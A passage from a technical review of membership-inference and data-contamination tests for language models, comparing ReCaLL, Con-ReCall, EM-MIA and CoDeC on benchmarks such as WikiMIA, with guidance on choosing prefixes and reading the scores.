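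The figures are steadier at an FPR of 5%. Wang and colleagues ran ReCaLL on four of the six models and, at this FPR, detected between 45% and 49% of members on average at each length, while no baseline averaged more than 22%.

Choosing the best of 12 shot counts on the test texts inflates the AUC, but only a little here. Wang and colleagues fixed the number at seven and got average AUCs of 0.884, 0.911 and 0.900. On the same four models, Xie and colleagues' best results average 0.908, 0.931 and 0.917, about 0.02 higher. In *Fast-MIA*, Takahashi and Ishihara (2026) wrote a new implementation and used only three shots. On 32-word texts with LLaMA-30B, they got an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.694 for loss. Xie and colleagues reported the same ReCaLL AUC for that model. ReCaLL's large lead on WikiMIA is therefore reproducible and does not depend on tuning the number of shots.

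An AUC above 0.9 still leaves many errors. In Takahashi and Ishihara's test, a threshold that catches 95% of members also misclassifies 28.5% of non-members, compared with 84.3% for loss.

### How many shots to use

In Xie and colleagues' tests on Pythia-12B, ReCaLL beat the baselines with just one shot. Adding shots improved the AUC until the input filled the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. The AUC then levelled off for texts of 64 and 128 words, because the researchers' code kept only as many shots as would fit. The 32-word texts did not reach the limit even with 28 shots.

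The best number of shots for 32-word texts was 6 or 7 on all six models, but for 128-word texts it ranged from 4 for OPT-66B to 11 for Mamba. These numbers were selected on the test texts themselves, and neighbouring values probably did almost as well, so OPT-66B may not need fewer shots than Mamba. A tester without labelled texts for tuning can fix the number at 7, as Wang and colleagues did, if the prefix and the longest target fit together in the context window.

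A prefix that is too long can make the test much less accurate without producing an error message. Kim and colleagues used 12 shots throughout and averaged over five random choices of prefix. The average AUCs were 0.875 for 32-word texts and 0.889 for 64-word texts, close to the original results. For 128-word texts the average was only 0.787, mainly because of the LLaMA models. LLaMA-13B scored 0.688, compared with 0.925 in the original paper, and LLaMA-30B scored 0.718, compared with 0.912.

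Kim and colleagues suggest that 12 shots is probably not optimal here. A more specific explanation is that the input no longer fitted in the model's context window. Twelve shots and a target of 128 words each come to 1,664 words, or 2,080 tokens if a word averages 1.25 tokens, and LLaMA's window is 2,048 tokens. A model that fails beyond its window may give every target a similarly poor LL(x | P), and dividing by LL(x) then ranks the texts much as loss does. This is consistent with the loss scores of 0.677 and 0.703 on the same texts, and with the finding that replacing the non-members in the prefix with members made almost no difference. With shorter texts, the same replacement had lowered the AUC on the LLaMA models to 0.21 or less.

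Longer prefixes also take more computation. On one GPU, Takahashi and Ishihara needed 12 seconds to compute loss for the 32-word texts and 55 seconds to compute ReCaLL with three shots. Kim and colleagues estimate that computation grows with the square of the number of shots, or with its cube if the tester tries every number up to the maximum. Because every target has the same prefix, a tester can avoid much of this computation by processing the prefix once and reusing the stored results.

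When there are more non-members than fit in the window, the tester can divide them into several shorter prefixes, compute a ReCaLL score with each and average the scores. Xie and colleagues call this an ensemble. With 28 non-members and Pythia-12B, it compared with a single long prefix as follows:

| Method | AUC, 32 words | AUC, 64 words | AUC, 128 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prefix, up to 28 shots | 0.921 | 0.934 | 0.907 |
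| Average over several shorter prefixes | 0.930 | 0.949 | 0.915 |

Averaging over prefixes gains at most 1.5 points. It reduces the influence of any one unusual prefix, but it can't remove an error that all the prefixes share, such as the effect of their date or style. It also uses up labelled texts, because a non-member used in a prefix can't also be used to measure the FPR. Twenty-eight non-members are a quarter of those that WikiMIA has at 128 words.

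### Why the prefix might separate members from non-members

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they offer only limited theory for why ReCaLL works. The main explanations differ on whether the score actually detects that a model was trained on a text.

Xie and colleagues suggest that unseen context disturbs the model's predictions for text it has memorised. The model assigns members an unusually high LL, so their LL has further to fall. A non-member is unfamiliar whatever comes before it, so its LL should change less. A prefix made of members should have little effect on either group, because the model was trained on that text too. In their comparison with Pythia-6.9B, member prefixes changed the LLs of both groups much less than non-member prefixes did.

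The ReCaLL paper also compares the prefix to a small fine-tuning step. In in-context learning, a language model picks up a task from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. If this works like training, then a prefix of non-members acts like a brief round of training on them and shifts the model away from what it had memorised.

The evidence for this comparison comes from linear regression, a much simpler setting. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers to predict the output for a new input from example pairs of inputs and outputs. The transformers' answers closely matched those of standard methods such as gradient descent, which is also used to train language models. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that it is hard even to define what learning gradient descent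 would mean for functions in general. A ReCaLL prefix contains only passages of prose, with no input-output pairs. ReCaLL also worked just as well on Mamba, which is not a transformer, with an AUC above 0.90 at every length.

*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) argues that fine-tuning has already used up most of the possible improvement on members, while non-members still have room to improve. A suitable context imitates a further training step, so the change in LL indicates how much room is left. In this version of the comparison, the difference comes from non-members improving, not from members getting worse. The argument is about fine-tuned models and may not carry over to pretraining data.

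The simplest explanation for ReCaLL's ranking of WikiMIA texts does not require any memorisation. Wang and colleagues start from the principle that a text becomes more probable after similar text and less probable after dissimilar text, because language models tend to continue with more of the same. In WikiMIA, the non-members in the prefix come from the same period as the non-members being tested, so they are likely to share names, topics and phrases. This would help the model predict the non-members but give it little help with the older members. ReCaLL would then produce the same ranking on a model that had trained on neither group.

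The ratio alone cannot distinguish a fall among members from a rise among non-members. If the prefix had raised B's LL from −1.50 to −1.35 and left A's unchanged, B would score 0.90 and A 1.00, and A would still rank first. It is therefore worth checking which group moved. Wang and colleagues measured how far a prefix shifted the whole distribution of LLs for each group:

| Target texts | After a prefix of members | After a prefix of non-members |
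|---|---|---|
| Members | little change | clear fall |
| Non-members | fall | rise |

The shifts were larger overall for non-members than for members, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that context barely affects unfamiliar text. The rise among non-members prefixed with other non-members fits both the similarity explanation and the idea that non-members have more room to improve.

Wang and colleagues also ran ReCaLL on WikiMIA texts that ChatGPT had paraphrased. They tested Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA-30B, and across the six combinations of model and text length, the AUC rose in two and fell by less than one point in the others. As with Min-K%, a test that detected memorised wording should have lost more accuracy. The models might still have memorised facts or names that survive the paraphrase, so this result does not rule out memorisation completely.

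Xie and colleagues averaged the change in log-probability at each token position and found that most of it fell on the first few tokens, whether or not the prefix and the target were in the pretraining data. At the start of the text, any prefix supplies missing information, such as the language, the subject or the fact that the text is an encyclopedia article. The prefix adds less at later tokens because the model can already use the earlier part of the text to predict them. Much of the change in LL therefore probably reflects this kind of information rather than anything specific to a memorised passage.

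The changes were also largest when the prefix and the target had the same membership. If the prefix acted mainly by disturbing memorisation, members after a non-member prefix should have changed the most. Xie and colleagues interpret the result as a tendency to continue with text of the same membership. In WikiMIA, however, texts with the same membership also come from the same period, so a tendency to continue with similar text would produce the same result. Separating these explanations requires a test on texts matched for date and style.

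Scores also depend on length because the prefix mainly affects the opening tokens. Suppose a prefix lowers the log-probabilities of those tokens by 6 in total and leaves the rest unchanged. In a text of 40 tokens with an LL of −3.0, the LL falls by 0.15 and the score is 1.05. In a text of 160 tokens with the same LL, it falls by about 0.04 and the score is 1.01. This is one more reason to cut all texts to the same length. The separator between the prefix and the target should also stay the same, since it comes directly before the tokens that change most.

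In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that bears only indirectly on these explanations. They distinguish between the information that a simple classifier can recover from a model's internal state and the information that the model uses to compute token probabilities. When they fine-tuned models on known members, both measures changed differently for members and non-members. In attacks that use reinforcement learning to train a model further on reconstructing candidate texts, the difference appeared mainly in the information that the model used.

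An intervention can therefore bring out a membership signal without adding much information about the text to the model's internal state, and a prefix might conceivably do the same. But the attacks that Dai and colleagues studied changed the model's parameters, which a prefix does not do. The extra training also weakened the model's use of the information less for members than for non-members, whereas ReCaLL relies on the prefix reducing likelihood more for members.

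## Choosing the prefix

The tester's main decision in ReCaLL is which texts to put in the prefix. When Kim and colleagues tested it on the 32-word texts in WikiMIA, the average AUC ranged from 0.241 to 0.900, depending only on how they picked the 12 prefix texts. With an AUC of 0.241, the score usually ranks texts outside the training data as more likely to be in it than texts that are.

### Finding texts the model has not seen

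ReCaLL needs texts that the tester knows to be non-members. The surest candidates are texts that were unwritten or unpublished when the developer collected the training data. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes options for two kinds of tester. A tester who works with the developer can write new documents and keep them private. An outside tester can use public documents that appeared after the training cutoff, the date of the newest text in the training data, if the model version is fixed. If the developer does not state a cutoff, the release date of that version is a safe substitute.

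A recently published text can still contain old sentences, as when a news report reprints an old press release. Searching the web for a few long phrases from each candidate can help identify texts with older material, which are best discarded. Kim and colleagues mention strings of random characters as another source of text that is certain to be a non-member. They did not test this, and the results on domain below suggest that such strings would make a poor prefix.

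When no suitable documents exist, a tester can have another language model write them. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o a text and asked for a new passage of similar length, domain and style. They compared the resulting prefixes with real non-members on WikiMIA:

| Model | Prefix | AUC, 32 words | AUC, 64 words | AUC, 128 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | synthetic | 0.837 | 0.871 | 0.830 |
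| Pythia-6.9B | real | 0.916 | 0.930 | 0.926 |
| Pythia-12B | synthetic | 0.854 | 0.903 | 0.864 |
| Pythia-12B | real | 0.882 | 0.888 | 0.878 |
| LLaMA-13B | synthetic | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.905 |
| LLaMA-13B | real | 0.922 | 0.952 | 0.925 |

Synthetic prefixes scored up to ten points lower than real ones on Pythia-6.9B and two or three points lower on LLaMA-13B, but sometimes scored higher on Pythia-12B. All of them beat Min-K%++. However, the texts that GPT-4o imitated came from the WikiMIA test set and were a random mix of members and non-members. The experiment therefore shows that a tester does not need to know which seed texts are non-members, but it does not show that the method works when all the seeds are members. A tester who suspects that a model was trained on an entire benchmark and takes seeds from that benchmark may be giving GPT-4o only members. Xie and colleagues report no result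 for that case.

The synthetic prefixes are also some of the better evidence that ReCaLL detects more than dates. Using Pythia-6.9B and 32-word texts, Kim and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.670 when the prefix was a random mix of member and non-member texts from WikiMIA. Imitations of mixed texts, written by GPT-4o, raised this to 0.837, perhaps because Pythia had never seen their wording. If only the prefix's period and subject mattered, the imitations should have worked about as well as the originals. The comparison is loose, since GPT-4o was told to match the domain and style of its seed text but wasn't told to match its date, and may have written about more recent events.

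### Matching the domain

Prefix texts should come from the same kind of source as the texts under test. Xie and colleagues tried prefixes from three sources with Pythia-12B, all of them dated after the model's cutoff, and compared them with the original prefix of WikiMIA non-members:

| Prefix or baseline | AUC, 32 words | AUC, 64 words | AUC, 128 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA non-members | 0.882 | 0.888 | 0.878 |
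| Other Wikipedia text | 0.833 | 0.871 | 0.865 |
| arXiv papers | 0.734 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| GitHub | 0.724 | 0.695 | 0.688 |
| Min-K%++, no prefix | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.727 |
| Min-K%, no prefix | 0.677 | 0.679 | 0.702 |

With a GitHub prefix, ReCaLL only ties with Min-K%++ at 32 words and is less accurate at the longer lengths, even though the prefix texts are non-members. Some of its remaining accuracy probably comes from LL(x), the denominator of the ReCaLL score.

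The results were more encouraging with prefixes made from Wikipedia passages outside the benchmark, which lowered the score by five points at 32 words and by less than two at the other lengths. Xie and colleagues conclude that ReCaLL does not depend on features specific to the WikiMIA texts. But the new passages come from the same website as the test's non-members and were written after the same cutoff, so the shared period could still account for much of the result.

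This complicates the advice to match the domain. The prefix should resemble the suspected members and the non-members equally, because otherwise similarity alone can raise the AUC. In WikiMIA, where the two groups come from different periods, no prefix can resemble both equally. In a real test, the closest thing to a neutral prefix is often unpublished material from the same producer, such as questions that a benchmark's makers wrote for it but never released.

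### One prefix for every target

Xie and colleagues tried to choose the most suitable prefix for each target in a test with Pythia-12B. They ranked all the texts in WikiMIA by their similarity to the target, using TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones.

| Prefix | AUC, 32 words | AUC, 64 words | AUC, 128 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most similar texts to each target | 0.741 | 0.761 | 0.776 |
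| Moderately similar texts | 0.669 | 0.716 | 0.702 |
| The least similar texts | 0.572 | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| The same non-members for every target | 0.882 | 0.888 | 0.878 |

Similar texts made better individual prefixes than dissimilar ones, but one shared prefix beat them all by at least ten points. The pool they were drawn from included members, as it did for the random individual prefixes described earlier. A fair comparison would have used only the most similar non-members.

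Choosing carefully among the non-members improves AUC only a little. Xie and colleagues made three prefixes from random non-members, and the resulting AUCs differed by less than three points at every length. Kim and colleagues found wide variation when they used each text alone as a prefix, and they describe ReCaLL as highly sensitive to the choice. These findings can both be true because a prefix of several texts averages out their differences. Even when Kim and colleagues used the true labels to pick the 12 most effective texts, the average AUC at 32 words rose only from 0.875 to 0.900. A tester can therefore choose at random, as long as the pool contains only non-members from the right domain.

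### What a prefix of members does

Choosing the prefix at random fails when the pool contains members. On 32-word texts, Kim and colleagues got an average AUC of 0.241 with prefixes made of 12 members. Reversing the sign of every score would raise it to 0.759, about the same as Min-K%++ at 0.750. With LLaMA-30B the AUC was 0.140, or 0.860 after reversal, higher than any baseline on that model.

This appears to conflict with the claim by Xie and colleagues that a member prefix barely changes the LL of either group, which would suggest an AUC closer to 0.5. However, Xie and colleagues judged the effect by the size of the shifts, whereas AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the ratios of members cluster tightly around 1.00 and those of non-members around 1.03, the shift is tiny but the two groups are almost completely separated. The number of shots also differed, as Xie and colleagues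 plotted the shifts with five and Kim and colleagues used 12. With Pythia-6.9B and 128-word texts, a single-member prefix typically gave an AUC near 0.5, while 12 members gave 0.246.

Kim and colleagues left the prefix texts in the test set, where their scores are close to zero. This flaw slightly exaggerates the reversal, but the prefix texts are only 12 of about 390 members, so including them lowers the AUC by less than 0.01.

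The shifts that Wang and colleagues measured fit the reversal better, since a member prefix lowered the LL of non-members and left members almost unchanged. The same shifts may also explain the results for individual prefixes, if the texts most similar to a WikiMIA target tend to come from its own period and so share its membership. Nobody has checked that assumption, but the predictions match the order of the results at 32 words:

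| Prefix | Expected change for members | Expected change for non-members | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same non-members for every target | fall | rise | 0.882 |
| The most similar texts to each target | little | rise | 0.741 |
| The least similar texts to each target | fall | fall | 0.572 |
| The same members for every target | little | fall | 0.241 |

The last figure is an average over six models, and the others are for Pythia-12B.

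### Con-ReCall: a second prefix made of members

Wang and colleagues turned these opposite effects into a test called Con-ReCall. It scores each target after two prefixes, one of non-members and one of members:

Con-ReCall(x) = [LL(x | P_non-member) − γ × LL(x | P_member)] / LL(x)

This score is the usual ReCaLL score minus a weight γ times the score the same text gets with a member prefix. At γ = 0, it reduces to ReCaLL.

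They measured the shifts with the signed Wasserstein distance, which adds up the gaps between the cumulative distributions of LL with and without the prefix. The distance is positive if the prefix raised the average LL and negative if it lowered it. A prefix that shifts many texts slightly can therefore have the same distance as one that shifts a few texts a lot.

The two earlier example texts show why subtraction helps. After the non-member prefix, A scores 1.25 and B scores 1.04. Suppose a member prefix leaves A's LL at −1.60 and lowers B's from −1.50 to −1.80, giving ratios of 1.00 for A and 1.20 for B.

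| γ | A (member) | B (non-member) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ReCaLL) | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.16 | 0.41 |

The difference doubles as γ goes from 0 to 1. This improves the ranking of a whole dataset only if the spread of scores within each group does not grow as fast.

On WikiMIA the improvement was large. The figures are averages over four models:

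| Score | AUC, 32 words | AUC, 64 words | AUC, 128 words | TPR at 5% FPR, 32 words | TPR, 64 words | TPR, 128 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCaLL | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 45.1% | 48.7% | 48.3% |
| Con-ReCall | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.957 | 75.1% | 83.5% | 75.9% |

Wang and colleagues tried ten values of γ, from 0.1 to 1.0, on the test texts and reported the best result. That inflates the figures somewhat, but with Pythia-6.9B all ten values beat ReCaLL. Niu and colleagues fixed γ at 1 in a related test and found little difference between 0.75 and 1, so a tester without labelled texts for tuning could reasonably use 1.

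The need for known members is a bigger obstacle. Wang and colleagues took seven members and seven non-members from WikiMIA itself and removed them from the evaluation for every method. They also tried to do without known members. GPT-4o described seven major events from before 2020, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall and the 1969 Moon landing, and the model under test completed shortened versions of the descriptions. The completions then served as the member prefix. With Pythia-6.9B, almost the whole gain disappeared:

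| Score | AUC, 32 words | AUC, 64 words | AUC, 128 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCaLL | 0.870 | 0.906 | 0.907 |
| Con-ReCall, members imitated by the model | 0.875 | 0.918 | 0.912 |
| Con-ReCall, real members from WikiMIA | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.966 |

An outside tester can look for real members in sources that developers commonly use. Niu and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv, which are part of the Pile and therefore of Pythia's training data. Texts from such sources are likely but not certain to be members, and they may differ in style from the texts under test.

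Dates are a greater concern for Con-ReCall than for ReCaLL. In WikiMIA, one prefix contains older articles and the other contains articles from 2023 onwards, so the difference between them would separate old texts from new ones even if the model had memorised neither. As with ReCaLL, paraphrasing the texts did little harm to detection. With Pythia-6.9B, the AUC rose from 0.960 to 0.971 at 32 words and fell by less than 0.01 at the other lengths.

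### EM-MIA: looking for good prefixes without labels

Kim and colleagues designed EM-MIA for testers who have no labelled texts. It is named after expectation maximisation, a statistical technique that alternates between guessing hidden labels and re-estimating whatever depends on them. EM-MIA guesses which texts are members, uses the guesses to find which texts make good prefixes, and then uses those prefixes to improve the guesses.

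Kim and colleagues used each WikiMIA text alone as a prefix and computed the AUC of the resulting ReCaLL scores against the known membership labels. They call this AUC the text's prefix score. With Pythia-6.9B and 128-word texts, non-members often had prefix scores above 0.7, while members clustered near 0.5. A text that works well as a prefix is therefore probably a non-member. Ranking the texts by prefix score alone separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.986.

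Without labels, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the ReCaLL score of every text x with every text p as a one-shot prefix. Later steps reuse these scores, so the model has to process each pair only once.
2. Give every text a starting membership score from a baseline. Kim and colleagues used Min-K%++.
3. Sort the texts by membership score and label the top half members and the bottom half non-members. These provisional labels are called pseudo-labels.
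4. For each text p, compute the AUC of the ReCaLL scores from prefix p, treating the pseudo-labels as if they were true. The result is the prefix score r(p).
5. Make −r(x) the new membership score of each text x, so that good prefixes count as likely non-members.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5. Kim and colleagues ran ten rounds, although the accuracy usually settled after four or five.

A small invented case shows how the method corrects its own mistakes. There are three members, M1 to M3, and three non-members, N1 to N3. A non-member prefix gives every member a ReCaLL score of 1.2 and every other non-member 1.0. A member prefix gives every text 1.0. The starting scores are wrong about M3 and N1. Leaving out each text's score with itself as the prefix, and counting ties as half a win, the first round gives:

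| Text | Starting pseudo-label | Prefix score r | Pseudo-label after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | member | 0.50 | member |
| M2 | member | 0.50 | member |
| M3 | non-member | 0.50 | member |
| N1 | member | 0.83 | non-member |
| N2 | non-member | 0.58 | non-member |
| N3 | non-member | 0.58 | non-member |

All six labels are now correct, and further rounds leave them unchanged. But if the starting scores had classified only M1 and N3 correctly, the prefix scores of the non-members would have been 0.42, 0.42 and 0.17. All three would then count as members, and the method would converge to labels that are wrong for all six texts.

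The ranking can come out reversed because the procedure treats the two groups symmetrically. Swapping the pseudo-labels changes every r to 1 − r, which reverses the ranking and reproduces the swap in the next round. Only the starting scores determine which group is labelled "member". Kim and colleagues saw one such reversal when they compared different starting scores and ways of computing r, and the AUC in that run fell towards zero. They note that reversals are hard to predict. A baseline that tends to score non-members above members on a tester's own data could cause one, and the output would not reveal the error.

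The table compares EM-MIA with various prefixes on the 32-word WikiMIA texts, averaged over six models:

| Method | Needs true labels | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCaLL, 12 random members | yes | 0.241 | 0.6% |
| ReCaLL, 12 random texts of either kind | no | 0.689 | 2.6% |
| Min-K%++, no prefix | no | 0.750 | 6.4% |
| ReCaLL, 12 random non-members | yes | 0.875 | 13.7% |
| ReCaLL, the 12 best prefixes | yes | 0.900 | 14.6% |
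| EM-MIA | no | 0.977 | 61.2% |

ReCaLL did worse than Min-K%++ when its prefix was made of random unlabelled texts, so much of its advantage on WikiMIA depends on having known non-members. EM-MIA needs no known non-members and still beat every other method in the table, with AUCs of 0.982 and 0.969 at the longer lengths.

EM-MIA performs well partly because it uses far more information about each text. ReCaLL measures how one prefix changes a text's likelihood, while EM-MIA also uses the text as a prefix and measures how it changes the likelihoods of several hundred others. This makes EM-MIA good at finding whatever difference separates the texts in a dataset into groups. In WikiMIA, members and non-members also differ by date, and nothing in the algorithm favours separating texts by membership rather than date. On texts that Kim and colleagues drew at random from a single training corpus,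 its AUC was about 0.51, close to chance.

Step 3 of EM-MIA always labels half of the texts as members, even if the model trained on all of them or none of them. The method also needs a computation for every pair of texts, which means about 600,000 pairs for the 776 WikiMIA texts of 32 words. The total computation grows with the square of the number of texts, though Kim and colleagues estimate that for about a thousand texts it is comparable to ReCaLL's when the tester tries many different numbers of shots.

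### Mislabelled prefix texts

A tester who picks texts by date or source will sometimes be wrong about one of them. Niu and colleagues measured the damage in September 2026 with WPMIA, a test that estimates probabilities from the model's generated text. Like Con-ReCall with γ = 1, it subtracts the score after seven members from the score after seven non-members. They exchanged texts between the two prefixes and ran the test on Pythia-6.9B and the 32-word texts:

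| Prefixes | Texts in the wrong prefix | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 of 14 | 0.848 | 27.9% |
| One exchanged from each | 2 of 14 | 0.798 | 15.8% |
| Three exchanged from each | 6 of 14 | 0.487 | 6.1% |
| Shuffled at random | 8 of 14 | 0.481 | 5.1% |
| Synthetic | not applicable | 0.753 | 14.8% |
| Correctly labelled GitHub text | not applicable | 0.565 | 8.1% |

One wrong text in each prefix lowered the AUC by five points but cut the detection rate at 5% FPR almost in half, so the AUC alone understates the harm. With three wrong texts in each, the test was no better than guessing. The "non-member" prefix then contains four non-members and three members, and the other prefix contains the reverse. The two prefixes have nearly the same effect, so subtracting one effect from the other leaves almost nothing.

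ReCaLL has no second prefix to cancel the first, so it may fail more gradually as members enter the prefix. Kim and colleagues' random prefixes, which contained about as many members as non-members on average, still gave an AUC of 0.670 on the same model and text length. As the share of members rises, the AUC must fall towards the 0.249 that prefixes made up only of members gave on that model. A tester who mistakes a whole source of members for non-members therefore gets a test that tends to rank non-members as more likely to be members.

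The GitHub result is the lowest of any with correct labels. Niu and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch in domain, but switching to GitHub texts also removed the difference in date between the two prefixes that was present with WikiMIA. The GitHub texts come from MIMIR, whose members and non-members are both from the Pile. The experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from each cause. Prefixes of Wikipedia text from the Pile, with the same targets, would help to separate them.

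### Label leakage

Label leakage occurs when a test gets information about the true labels that it would not have in real use. ReCaLL risks this whenever the prefix comes from the evaluation set, because the tester then knows that certain texts in that set are non-members. In *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, Tao and Shokri (2026) repeat the objection to the MIMIR code that they made in their preprint, *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, and again leave ReCaLL out. They argue that an attacker should have no information that distinguishes non-members from members before the test begins, even if the score never uses the labels.

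Xie and colleagues removed the prefix texts before scoring, but this solves only part of the problem, because the remaining non-members still come from the same source as the prefix. In WikiMIA, a tester who knows 12 non-members also has 12 examples of what an article from 2023 looks like. A program could rank the other texts by how many words they share with those examples, without using a language model, and might do fairly well. Removing the same texts from every method's evaluation, as Wang and colleagues and Niu and colleagues did, gives all methods the same test set, but the baselines still lack the information in those examples.

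This matters more if members and non-members differ in date or style, because the prefix then carries that difference into every score. If they differ only in membership, a dozen known non-members give no information about the rest, and removing them from scoring is enough. Xie and colleagues' results with a Wikipedia prefix that did not come from the test set suggest that using test texts directly accounts for at most five points of AUC, but the shared time period could account for much more.

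It is reasonable to assume that a tester has some non-members, since anyone can write new text or find recent documents. In practice, however, those texts don't match the non-members among the candidates as closely as they do in a benchmark. Accuracy measured with a prefix from the evaluation set therefore likely overstates the accuracy a tester would get with a prefix found elsewhere. A useful control is to rank the targets by their word overlap with the prefix. If that ranking separates the labelled members from the labelled non-members about as well as ReCaLL does, the ReCaLL result is not evidence of memorisation.

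### A selection procedure

The following procedure avoids the main errors. It assumes probability access and a set of texts whose membership the tester wants to determine.

1. Describe the target texts by source, date, subject, format and length. The prefix has to match them on as many of these as possible.
2. Collect at least 30 texts that the model cannot have trained on. Unpublished material from the same producer is best, followed by documents from the same source that appeared after the model's release. If neither exists, have a different language model write passages in the same style, and expect lower accuracy.
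3. Search for long phrases from each text and discard any that contain older material. A wrong text does the most damage at a low FPR, where accusations depend on it.
4. Choose seven texts at random for the prefix and another seven for a second prefix. Keep the rest for measuring the FPR. Do this before computing any scores, and never take a prefix text from the targets.
5. Check that the prefix and the longest target fit in the model's context window. Use the same prefix, in the same order, for every target.
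6. Score the targets with both prefixes and compare the two rankings. Two prefixes from the same pool should largely agree. If they do not, look for a member or an unusual text in one of them, or average the scores over more prefixes.
7. If some texts from the same source are certain to be members, score them along with the unused non-members. This is the only way to confirm the direction of the score. Some of these members can also form a second prefix for Con-ReCall with γ = 1, but then they can't also serve as labelled test texts.
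8. Rank the labelled texts by word overlap with the prefix as a control, and record where every prefix text came from so that others can repeat the test.

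## Testing a whole dataset with in-context examples

An evaluator who suspects contamination usually wants an answer about a whole benchmark, and may have no known non-members to put in a ReCaLL prefix. CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) takes its context from the suspect dataset and gives the whole dataset a single score. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) bases the method on the observation that adding an example from the same dataset to the context usually helps a model predict an item if the dataset is new to it, but tends to make the item harder to predict if the model has trained on the dataset. NVIDIA, where Zawalski and colleagues did the work, distributes CoDeC as a packaged tool with ready-made tasks for benchmarks such as the AIME 2024 mathematics competition problems. Other researchers have begun to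 use it, and *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies it to the benchmarks in its experiments.

### Computing the CoDeC score

1. Draw a random sample of items from the dataset. Zawalski and colleagues used 1,000 and found that 100 already gave stable scores. They cut continuous text, such as a book, into pieces of 600 characters.
2. Run each item x through the model alone and average the log-probabilities of its tokens, leaving out the first ten.
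3. Put another randomly chosen item from the dataset in front of x, separated by a blank line. Run the model again and average over the same tokens of x.
4. Subtract the first average from the second to get Δ(x). Zawalski and colleagues repeated this with five different context items and averaged the results.
5. Count the items whose LL fell:

CoDeC score = (number of items with Δ(x) < 0) / (number of items)

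Δ(x) is negative exactly when the ReCaLL ratio is above 1. Unlike ReCaLL, CoDeC changes the context from item to item, needs no known non-members and scores only the dataset as a whole. Δ(x) can be negative for more than half of the items even in a dataset the model was not trained on, so a negative value for one item is poor evidence about that item.

CoDeC's score also doesn't depend on the size of the change, so a fall from −2.10 to −2.11 counts as much as a fall from −1.40 to −1.90. This lets a tester compare models whose probabilities are on different scales, but it also means that many tiny falls produce a high score. CoDeC leaves out the first ten tokens, which removes most of the effect that Xie and colleagues measured with ReCaLL, because that effect was concentrated at the start of the text. CoDeC measures only the smaller change that remains, and it cannot score items of ten tokens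 or fewer.

The tester should use only text that would have appeared in a training copy, such as the bare question. If the tester adds a label like "Question:" to every item, its presence in the context item makes the target easier to predict, which lowers the score even for training data. When it is unclear whether part of an item appeared in training copies, leaving it out is safer, since CoDeC still gives high scores on cropped training items.

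Some chat and reasoning models need to be checked before CoDeC is used on them. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because it tended to end the text and start a dialogue. Its confidence fell even when the context was an exact copy of the target. A tester can run this copy test on a few items, and should not use CoDeC on a model whose confidence falls.

### How precise a score is

Suppose a tester samples 200 items and the LL of 164 of them falls. The CoDeC score is 164/200, or 82%. If each item is an independent trial, the standard error is

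√(0.82 × 0.18 / 200) = 0.027

and a rough 95% interval is 0.82 ± 1.96 × 0.027, or 77% to 87%.

Independence means the result for one item does not make the same result more likely for another. Benchmarks often violate this, for example when several questions refer to the same passage or follow the same template. If the 200 items came in 40 groups of five, and each group's items always rose or fell together, there would be only 40 independent results and the interval would be 70% to 94%. Sampling one item from each group avoids the problem.

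Zawalski and colleagues report that scores vary by less than 1% with 1,000 items, but that counts only the variation from choosing the context at random. The choice of items adds an uncertainty of about 2.4 points in either direction at a score of 82%. Scores on small benchmarks are much less precise. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a score of 84% has a confidence interval of roughly 71% to 97%.

### Results on datasets with known membership

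Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with public training data and between 410 million and 56 billion parameters. For each model, they collected parts of its training data, as well as datasets published after that data. They computed the AUC by counting each dataset as one item. The table shows four of the models and the combined result.

| Model | CoDeC | Loss | Min-K% | zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
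| Pythia 12B | 1.000 | 0.769 | 0.823 | 0.923 |
| RWKV-4 14B | 0.996 | 0.773 | 0.815 | 0.927 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.000 | 0.656 | 0.727 | 0.781 |
| Nemotron v2 9B | 1.000 | 0.837 | 0.976 | 0.982 |
| All 13 models | 0.999 | 0.757 | 0.785 | 0.896 |

RWKV-4 14B was the only model with any error. Its AUC of 0.996 corresponds to about one wrongly ordered pair of datasets in 250. CoDeC did slightly worse in the independent comparison by Lau and colleagues.

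These results do not isolate the effect of membership, because the seen and unseen datasets also contain different kinds of text. For the models trained on the Pile, the seen datasets include Wikipedia, GitHub code, arXiv papers and web pages. The unseen ones include benchmarks, three books, updates on the war in Ukraine, a computer's system log and a meeting transcript. Two passages from the same log or book share names, format and subject, so one usually helps a model predict the other, while two random web pages share very little. A measure of how much a dataset's items resemble each other could therefore separate many of these datasets, even if it did not detect whether the model was trained on them.

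Zawalski and colleagues tested for this effect by measuring how varied each dataset was. Variety correlated somewhat with the CoDeC score, but not enough to explain the separation. They also included two narrow subsets of the training data, Wikipedia articles about music and software licences from GitHub, and report that training datasets scored near 100% whatever their variety. Variety is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but these tests don't show whether a high score requires training on the texts themselves or only on similar ones.

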